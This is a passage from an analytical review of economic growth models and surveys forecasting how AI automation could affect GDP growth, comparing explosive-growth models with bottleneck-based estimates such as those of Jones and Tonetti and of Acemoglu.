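Y^((r + β − 1) / (1/φ + β))

With r = 0.32, λ = 1 and β = 1, the exponent is 0.24, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 18%, compared with 46% in Roodman's fit to world history. An automated economy that started at 5% growth would take about 70 years to reach 30%, assuming it was already on the path that the equations settle into. One that started at 15% would take about 14 years. So cheap machines matter even in the model with increasing returns, because they determine the growth rate from which acceleration starts.

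A higher r doesn't guarantee faster acceleration either. Elsewhere in their review, Erdil and Besiroglu use values from two meta-analyses of research productivity, which imply r = 1. But λ is only 0.2 in those estimates, so research responds weakly to extra spending. With β = 1, each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by just 12%.

In the same equations, if AI took over research but people still did everything else, physical inputs would mean capital alone, with β of about 0.3, and r + β would be 0.62. Growth would accelerate indefinitely only if r was above 0.7. Trammell and Korinek's broader review likewise finds that automating production would greatly raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, whereas automating research might not do so by itself.

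However, an average for the whole economy may be a poor guide to AI research. Better AI software can help design better chips, and better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers for the same money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model also includes an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive, defined as superexponential, if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

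Two feedbacks that would each die out separately can produce accelerating growth together. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a 1% improvement in software leads to research that adds 0.8%, which leads to another 0.64%, and so on. The gains shrink each round and add up to 5%. If the same improvement also speeds up chip design and raises spending on research, so that each 1% leads to a further 1.1%, every round is bigger than the previous one.

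In a simulation calibrated to recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite output, within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. The six years start when software research is fully automated, so the result doesn't show how many years from now explosive growth would start. The result also depends on whether current AI trends still hold when the system is changing very quickly, and on how much AI speeds up research.

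### Simulating the transition

Equations for an economy after full automation leave out the period when AI can do some jobs but not others. To simulate that period, Epoch AI built a larger model with three connected parts, *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025).

The model's first part converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second part converts effective compute into automation. More computation for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, while more computation for running the trained systems provides more digital workers for each of those tasks. The third part calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can adjust settings such as the computation needed for full automation, the returns to research and the cost of expanding capital quickly.

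*GATE* includes limits that the simpler models lack. Rapid construction costs more than gradual construction, energy and heat limit how much computation people can use, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. Users can also choose between two extreme assumptions about workers who lose their jobs: all of them move to tasks that AI can't yet do, or none work again.

Several other assumptions probably make the simulated growth too fast. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how AI will progress. Real investors don't know this, and they receive only part of the benefit when their research helps others. Epoch AI offers optional settings to account for both problems, and expects uncertainty to slow investment and automation. The model also leaves out the availability and quality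 of training data.

Some of *GATE*'s simplifications lower its estimates of output, such as leaving out productivity growth unrelated to AI. Others could raise or lower them, such as its fixed list of tasks, which does not allow new kinds of work to appear. The model also assumes that what people want to buy does not change as they become richer. Because it combines several uncertain relationships, an error in the link between computation and automation affects investment, and then all later computation. The model is therefore most useful for comparing assumptions, and the growth rate in any single run deserves only moderate confidence.

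### Physical limits, slow investment and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that can do nearly all human work might not cause explosive growth, and they give a rough probability that each one would prevent it.

Limited land and energy is one of them. They calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Trammell and Korinek put energy use even lower, at less than 1/5,000 of the sunlight reaching the surface. They add that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share isn't clearly rising, which suggests that resources are not yet a serious constraint.

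If output needed as much land per unit as it does today, there would be room for it to grow roughly 70-fold, which is 16 years of growth at 30% a year. Resource limits therefore seem to allow a period of explosive growth, though not a long one unless people use land more efficiently. Even with enough sunlight, the speed of growth would depend on how quickly people could build the equipment to collect it.

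There could also be a bottleneck that nobody has identified. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that since the beginning of farming, growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude and then met one major obstacle, the demographic transition. From this record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% probability of another such obstacle before growth becomes ten times faster. They lower this to between 10% and 33%, partly because r + β is well above one on current estimates. A single past obstacle is very little evidence for any of these percentages.

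The investment objection is that factories, power stations and data centres take time to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so the threshold for explosive growth is only twice what a large economy has already achieved in a single year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could also help with construction. When they add delays to their model, they report that growth falls only slightly.

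That reply seems too optimistic. In the equations for delayed investment, investment moves gradually towards the level that savings would allow. Suppose an economy would grow 30% a year without delays. If investment takes a year to close half of the gap, growth falls to 23%, and if it takes three years, growth falls to 17%. Both rates are still high, but they are below the 30% threshold. To reach 30% with the one-year delay, machines would have to be productive enough to support 43% growth without any delay.

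Using the central estimate of the brain's computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the number of people who work in the United States. Suitable software alone would therefore not have created an enormous new workforce, and a large investment in hardware might also be necessary.

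Governments could also slow growth deliberately. They could restrict large training runs, stop AI from working in hospitals or courts without human supervision, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to delay automation but not to prevent it everywhere for decades. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would make training harder to monitor, and the economic and military advantages of AI would give governments a reason to permit it. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power, since international agreements have limited the spread of weapons without stopping it.

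Their historical example is Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to protect its lead during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans from the 1780s until Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. But Britain kept using the technology at home, so the example is stronger evidence about how hard it is to stop technology from spreading than about whether a country would limit its own use.

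The stronger argument is that a few countries could raise world growth on their own. Suppose countries with a tenth of world output adopt AI freely and grow 50% a year, while the others restrict it and grow 3%. World growth starts below 8%. After about seven years, the fast-growing countries produce more than half of world output, and world growth passes 30%. To prevent this, regulation would have to cover nearly every country that could build the necessary industry, or slow the fast-growing countries.

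Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely", meaning a 10% to 33% chance, that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They give the same rating to bottlenecks in physical inputs, slow automation, AI systems too unreliable to work without people, and errors in measuring GDP. They put four other objections at 1% to 10%: that research will prove harder than expected, that people will insist on human-made goods, that earlier technologies did not accelerate growth, and that growth will reach the fundamental limits of physics.

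They also argue that explosive growth could happen without complete automation. If AI did 90% of tasks very cheaply, people could concentrate on the other 10%, and output might rise 100-fold even with those tasks as a bottleneck. This would be a one-time gain, but spread over ten years it would amount to 58% growth a year. The size of the gain depends on how much the remaining tasks limit production, and its speed depends on how long it takes to automate the others.

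They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, given nearly complete automation. Davidson's 2021 report tentatively put the probability at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. Suppose the objections are independent, each of the five more serious ones has a 20% chance of being decisive, and each of the other four has a 5% chance. Then the probability that none of them prevents explosive growth is only 27%.

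Erdil and Besiroglu justify a higher probability by arguing that the objections are related. For instance, an AI that was extremely good at solving problems would help overcome many bottlenecks at once. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the final probability depend on a judgement about how powerful advanced AI will be, which can't be derived from any of the growth models.

The agreement among these models is also weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. Davidson wrote the 2021 report and co-wrote the 2026 paper, Korinek co-wrote that paper and the earlier review, and Erdil and Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which built *GATE*. More importantly, all the models assume that investment can eventually supply a cheap substitute for human labour. Fast growth follows from fairly ordinary economics if it can, but the same equations can give much lower growth if some essential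 work stays scarce or expensive.

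## Growth models in which bottlenecks keep growth moderate

If AI can do most work but not all of it, the remaining work can hold back the whole economy. A car factory with unlimited engines but tyres for only a hundred cars can make only a hundred cars. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links, or bottlenecks. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the car factory, σ is zero. If σ is between zero and one, extra engines help somewhat, but even an infinite supply leaves output finite. If σ is one or above, making a single task infinitely productive makes output infinite.

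### How much partial automation raises output

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, labour is its only scarce input, and workers can move freely from one task to another. AI then makes a share s of the tasks free. This multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Part of the gain comes from workers changing jobs. If half of the tasks become free, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which by itself doubles output. The rest comes from having unlimited amounts of the free tasks. At σ = 0.5 this doubles output again, for a fourfold increase in total. If workers can't move, perhaps because few accountants can become nurses, only the second gain remains and the exponent is −σ/(1−σ).

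| Tasks made free | Can workers move? | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | Yes | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 50% | No | No gain | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | No | No gain | 2.7 times | 10 times |

These are one-time gains. If output rises fourfold over ten years, the economy grows about 15% a year; over thirty years, the same rise is less than 5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that explosive growth doesn't require complete automation relies on the 100-fold gain. So weak links keep growth moderate only if automation is also slow, σ is low, or workers have trouble changing jobs.

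In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the version without job changes to estimate the effect of machines becoming infinitely good at part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If everything it does became free, GDP would rise by less than 1% at σ = 0.3 and by about 2% at σ = 0.5. If machines did half of all labour at no cost, which Jones and Tonetti use as a stand-in for automating cognitive work, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, rise by 50% at σ = 0.5, and more than triple at σ = 0.75.

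The value of σ is therefore crucial, but there is little direct evidence about it. Most studies estimate how easily capital can replace labour in the economy as a whole, and the estimates of this elasticity that Jones and Tonetti cite range from about 0.3 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines, so σ itself should be lower, and Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. They also point out that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to the owners of information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing substituted easily for everything else, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. But all this evidence comes from economies in which people did a large part of the work, and nobody knows whether σ would stay the same if a third of the economy became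 nearly free.

### Baumol's cost disease

The falling income share of computers is an example of Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become much more productive and others don't, the products of the slow industries become relatively expensive. If people still need them, the slow industries take a growing share of spending and pull down the growth rate of the whole economy.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and half of all spending goes to tasks whose cost then falls a hundredfold relative to the others. Their share of spending drops from 50% to 9%. An improvement of 10% a year in those tasks added about 5 percentage points to economic growth before the fall, but adds less than one afterwards.

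In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people. In their model, growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly everything, because the few tasks left to people become the bottleneck. But they also find that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both production and research.

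A model of this kind also explains how automation could have continued for two centuries without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the weak-links formula with σ = 0.5 gives growth of about 2% a year for as long as this continues. Growth accelerates only if the share of remaining tasks automated each year rises.

### What past automation implies about AI

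Jones and Tonetti try to measure this process in the United States. Since no statistical agency records which tasks machines do, they used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and identify which ones firms had automated for each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, and each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

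At σ = 0.3, that rate of automation would raise the productivity of labour, as their model defines it, by 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2.4% a year. It actually grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023, so almost none of the growth would have come from people getting better at the tasks they do, or from any other source. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

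In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, so it gains only later, as the machine improves. Growth also depends on automating more tasks. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with existing machines improving at the same rate as in reality. Machines would have kept getting cheaper, but they would have done the same third of the tasks, and the other two-thirds would have limited growth.

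This estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people would be 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The results have also changed as the work progressed. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

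To look ahead, they add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, much as in the explosive models. In the March 2026 version, they run the model with two sets of assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, incomes become infinite around 2060, but the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026) gives an everyday example of a weak link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

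An earlier draft, which used σ = 0.5, shows why acceleration can be so slow. In it, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always do 3% of tasks. Growth explodes in the first future, while in the second it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their own tasks. Yet the two paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, with output only 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. GDP statistics could therefore look the same for decades on either path.

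The draft approximates this acceleration by a hyperbola with c = 1.4, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 32%. Output would take 178 years to become infinite if growth started at 1.4% a year, and 50 years if it started at 5%. The feedback is strong enough for an explosion, but the low starting growth rate delays it. The forecast is also sensitive to early boosts to growth. When Jones and Tonetti made research 25% more productive from the start, output in 2040 was 22% above trend instead of 4%.

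### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu reaches an even lower forecast with a much simpler method, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 according to which a small fall in the cost of some tasks raises TFP by the size of the saving times the tasks' share of total spending. He then needs an estimate of each part:

- AI can affect about 20% of tasks.
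- Firms can profitably use it for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- It saves about 27% of the labour cost of each one, and labour makes up a little over half of total costs.

Multiplying these gives a total TFP gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27% figure mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

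Each of Acemoglu's estimates is open to challenge. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned his choices and obtained a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. His share of exposed tasks comes from ratings of what early language models could help with, and his share of profitable ones is based on the assumption that firms will adopt AI slowly. If AI could affect half of all tasks, firms used it for 60% of them and it cut labour costs by half, the same multiplication would give a gain of more than 8%.

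The method also leaves out most of the extra output from investment in new equipment, because it measures TFP. It ignores new products and faster research, which could matter more than doing existing work more cheaply. Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, but this doesn't necessarily make the estimate too low. When tasks are poor substitutes, the simple multiplication tends to exaggerate large gains, because the tasks that get cheaper make up a smaller share of total spending. Acemoglu's result is low mainly because of the numbers he uses as inputs.

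### Three scenarios to 2030

Forecasts range from Acemoglu's to the explosive ones partly because forecasters disagree about those numbers. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put different values into one model to compare the results. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026, though the views are the authors' own. Korinek has also worked on the explosive models and Charles Jones on the weak-links one, so researchers from the two approaches do work together.

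The model combines tasks into output with σ = 0.5, and AI affects only cognitive occupations such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of American workers. In each instance of a task, AI can either help the worker or replace the worker with capital. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, which differ in how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it helps, and how much of the work it does alone.

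| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
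| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Acemoglu's multiplication gives roughly the same TFP gains. In the substantial scenario, labour's 60% share of income × 30% × 40% × a log gain of 0.45 comes to 3.2%, while the exact answer is 2.9%. GDP rises much more than TFP because automation creates demand for equipment. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital and 32% higher GDP than it would have without AI. GDP would be only 21% higher if investors supplied much less capital, and 43% higher if they were willing to supply any amount at today's rate of return.

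Weak links also affect wages. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher because demand rises for work that AI can't do. Labour's share of income still falls from 60% to 45%, because machines take over tasks faster than the remaining tasks gain value.

A model with a σ of 0.5 and no automation of physical work produces growth of 15% a year, half the explosive threshold. But that growth couldn't continue for long without advances outside cognitive work. If AI made all cognitive tasks free, the weak-links formula would give a sevenfold rise in output, or about 22% a year if spread over ten years. Even that assumes that everyone who now works in an office could find equally useful work elsewhere.

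Robots are the most important omission and the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The model also leaves out most of the feedback from research. In the model, AI raises GDP, research receives the same share of that larger GDP as it would without AI, and the extra research slowly improves productivity. Even in the extreme scenario, this makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. Research doesn't improve AI itself, because each scenario sets the path of AI's abilities in advance. Korinek and colleagues say their model therefore can't produce a singularity, and its effects from innovation are probably a lower bound. But it also leaves out financial crises and the fall in demand that mass unemployment could cause, both of which could reduce growth.

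They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about the model's inputs. The median respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional at six of eight cognitive tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40% of the work it could do. From the 3,259 people who answered every question needed for the model, the researchers calculated a median GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030, with growth of 5.3% a year. This is close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the answers implied growth between 3% and 10%.

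Nobody in the survey forecast GDP, so these growth rates depend on the model as well as the answers. The answers varied widely. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% thought it would cut the time by at least half. 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would.

### Slow adoption

Firms may take years to adopt a technology that already works, because they have to reorganise jobs, retrain people and connect new software to old systems. American farmers took many years to switch to hybrid corn, and factory owners took decades to redesign their plants around electric motors. According to the Census Bureau data that Korinek and colleagues use, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and most of those used it for only a few tasks.

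Adoption has the same effect as ability in their model, because the model multiplies the two. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for those tasks 10% of the time, so it does 1.4% of all work. This share would have to double about every nine and a half months to reach 30% by the start of 2030, as in the extreme scenario. If AI became as capable as in that scenario but people used it for only 20% of the tasks it affected, it would do 10% of all work, less than in the substantial scenario.

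Weak links limit how much output can rise, while slow adoption slows the rise. If growth stays low because of slow adoption, much of the gain is still to come. The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so low growth until then would be compatible with any of them.

### What happens when no human task is left

The main reply to these models is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the human bottleneck. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario the post reports from Jones and Tonetti's work, which uses σ = 0.2.

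Jones and Tonetti agree that full automation would change the result. In their model, once machines can do every task, output depends on the number and quality of machines, as in the self-reproducing economy of the explosive models, and growth explodes. But they think people will probably, for at least several decades, keep doing some tasks, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or teaching a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

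That date rests on weak evidence. The post extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones and cites a few demonstrations of robot dexterity, but having software that can control a robot hand is different from having a large supply of cheap, reliable robots. The broader point is stronger, because Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast assumes that automation will continue much as it has since 1950, and a technology that learns new tasks by itself could break that pattern. Their computer-industry scenario shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

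Bayesian Investor overstates the case in saying that σ would stop mattering. Energy, land or minerals could become the new bottlenecks, and with a low σ, a shortage of any of them would hold back growth. But investment can increase the supply of energy and many materials, whereas it can't quickly produce more people.

So these models differ from the explosive ones in assuming that investment can't buy a substitute for human labour in every essential task. *GATE*, one of the explosive models, lets AI take over every task once it has enough computation. If some tasks always need people, growth must eventually slow down unless people keep getting much better at those tasks, but a very large boom could come first. At σ = 0.3, making 95% of tasks free raises output 72-fold if all workers can move into the remaining 5%, or 33% a year if this took fifteen years. If no workers can move, output rises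 only 3.6-fold, or about 9% a year over the same period.

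## What economists, AI experts and forecasters expect

Growth models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not which assumptions are right. In surveys, people who study AI or the economy make that judgement and use it to forecast. Most economists expect economic growth to rise by at most about one percentage point, even if AI advances rapidly. AI researchers give much more dramatic answers, but they were asked about technology rather than GDP.

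### Economic forecasts under three AI scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants took eight hours on average and explained their reasoning as well as giving numbers.

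Participants began by judging how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would use it.

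On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 13% and the public at 18%. Participants then forecast annual growth, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario came true. These are the medians:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
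| GDP, 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP, 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| TFP, five years to 2050 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| TFP, five years to 2050, if rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The economists' overall forecast is slightly optimistic by the standards of their profession. Of nine official and private growth forecasts for 2025–2029, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. But their forecast for the rapid scenario is low. Growth in the late 2040s would be 3.5%, below the American average of 4.1% between 1951 and 1973, and GDP in 2050 would be only 25% larger than in their main forecast. The weak-links formula gives a gain of about 35% if AI makes half of all tasks free and σ is 0.3, even when no worker can change jobs.

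When economists explained why capable AI would add so little to growth, they most often cited slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had almost two decades to adopt AI that already surpassed people at most tasks. AI Frontiers puts the equivalent delay at 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers.

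Both groups also saw some chance of growth well above their median forecasts. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7%, and the typical AI expert gave a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%. Multiplying the economists' 10% by the 14% chance they gave to rapid AI progress by 2030 yields only about a 1.4% chance of both, and explosive growth would be even less likely.

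Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. Reweighting the answers for experience and location hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for any difference in opinion between economists who would spend a day thinking about AI and those who wouldn't.

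The wording of the scenario question matters too, because participants had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its own panel, LEAP, and first presented the result as a 23% probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute changed this description after a critic objected, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panellists will choose the rapid scenario. An expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario.

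### Disagreement about AI and about its economic effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues could test this because they had asked for growth forecasts that assumed a particular level of AI progress. They found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about the effects of AI progress, rather than about how much progress there will be. Differences between the groups were also small compared with differences within each group, so whether someone is an economist or an AI expert is a weak predictor of their forecast.

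This result is limited because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the growth forecasts run to 2050. Two people could agree that AI will surpass humans at most tasks by 2030, but one might expect it to take over every remaining task by 2040 while the other expects people to keep some of them. Their forecasts for 2050 would differ because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, yet the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economic effects. The models of explosive growth and of weak links also differ on whether AI takes over all the remaining tasks.

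When they pooled the forecasts, the researchers also counted any growth above 10% as 10%. This stops a few extreme answers from determining the result, but it removes the difference between a strong boom and explosive growth.

### AI researchers on faster technological progress

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers more directly about acceleration. Its surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical work. The surveys asked researchers to assume that HLMI would exist and estimate the chance that it would make technological progress about ten times faster. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, describes this as the chance of "explosive global technological improvement" two years after HLMI.

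*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, though each answered only some of the questions. The median answers were a 20% chance that technological progress would become ten times faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

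A tenfold rise in today's measured TFP growth would bring it to roughly 10% a year. The AI experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected 2.5% in the rapid scenario. The two results can be consistent, because HLMI covers every task and the rapid scenario only most of them, and because AI Impacts did not tie "technological improvement" to any economic statistic. A researcher might think of the number of inventions or the power of the best machines, which need not grow at the same rate as TFP.

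Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers' forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks. Researchers who were asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the results of the two methods because they didn't know which was more accurate.

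The most recent edition, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, brought the date for HLMI forward to 2042. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date for all occupations was still 56 years later. About 10% of the invited researchers responded. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

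Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve, which could bias their forecasts.

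### Published estimates of AI's effect on growth

Individual forecasts vary far more than the survey medians. The table below combines estimates from earlier sections with forecasts by the bank Goldman Sachs, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the economist Alex Arnon, who used the Penn Wharton Budget Model. It also includes a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AGI arrives. AI Frontiers and Karger and colleagues cite all four. Where a source gives total growth, the table subtracts a baseline of 2%.

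| Source and date | Added growth, points a year | Method | Prediction or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 (TFP) | Share of tasks times cost savings | Prediction |
| Arnon, 2025 | 0.15 until 2035 | Budget model | Prediction |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | Exposure of each industry to AI | Prediction |
| Surveyed economists, 2026 | 0.5 | Median opinion | Prediction |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.5–1.3 (TFP) | Share of tasks times cost savings | Prediction |
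| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 (labour productivity) | Comparison with earlier technologies | Prediction |
| Surveyed economists, 2026 | 1.5 in the late 2040s | Median opinion, given rapid AI progress | Scenario |
| Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026 | 0.4–13.4 in the year to 2030 | Task model | Three scenarios |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Up to 16 | Growth model with AGI | Scenario |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | About 30 | Simulation of computing, automation and output | Scenario |

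Every figure above 1.5 points describes a scenario. Acemoglu estimates what will happen over ten years, while Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if AGI arrived, so they could both be right. The range from 0.1 to 30 points therefore exaggerates how much people disagree about the same event. An average of the estimates would also be meaningless, because it would depend on how many scenarios one happened to include.

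Still, the choice of what to model reflects a real disagreement, which AI Frontiers traces partly to how economists think about difficult work. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough, where success depends on context and is difficult to check. He expects AI to learn hard tasks mainly by imitating people, and so not to do them much better than an average person. Korinek places tasks on a continuous scale of difficulty, with AI able to do harder ones as developers use more computation and data. Goldman Sachs and the OECD agree more about AI's abilities, but the bank expects profits to overcome regulation and habit, while the OECD expects those obstacles to last.

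### The probability of explosive growth

Few people have published a probability of explosive growth with their reasons. Clancy and Besiroglu did so in their 2023 debate, where explosive growth meant tenfold growth lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%, assuming AI automates most of the tasks that people do. Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80% likely to arrive this century, so his chance of both was about 52%.

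Clancy applies the weak-links argument to invention. If each year every research task takes 1% more work because discoveries get harder, and machines take over 1% of the tasks, the people freed by automation are only enough to do the extra work. Technology keeps advancing at the old pace unless automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

Besiroglu expects change to become much faster with advanced AI. Older machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them, whereas a single AI system could learn many jobs at once. He also argues that bottlenecks have to be large to matter, and that automation could multiply output by ten or a hundred even if people still did a quarter of all tasks.

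The weak-links formula supports this only in part. If a quarter of tasks are left to people and workers can move into them, a tenfold gain in output requires a σ of about 0.4, and a hundredfold gain requires about 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output rises sevenfold, or about 10% a year if the rise takes twenty years. That would be an enormous change, but the growth rate would be only half of what Besiroglu and Clancy call explosive.

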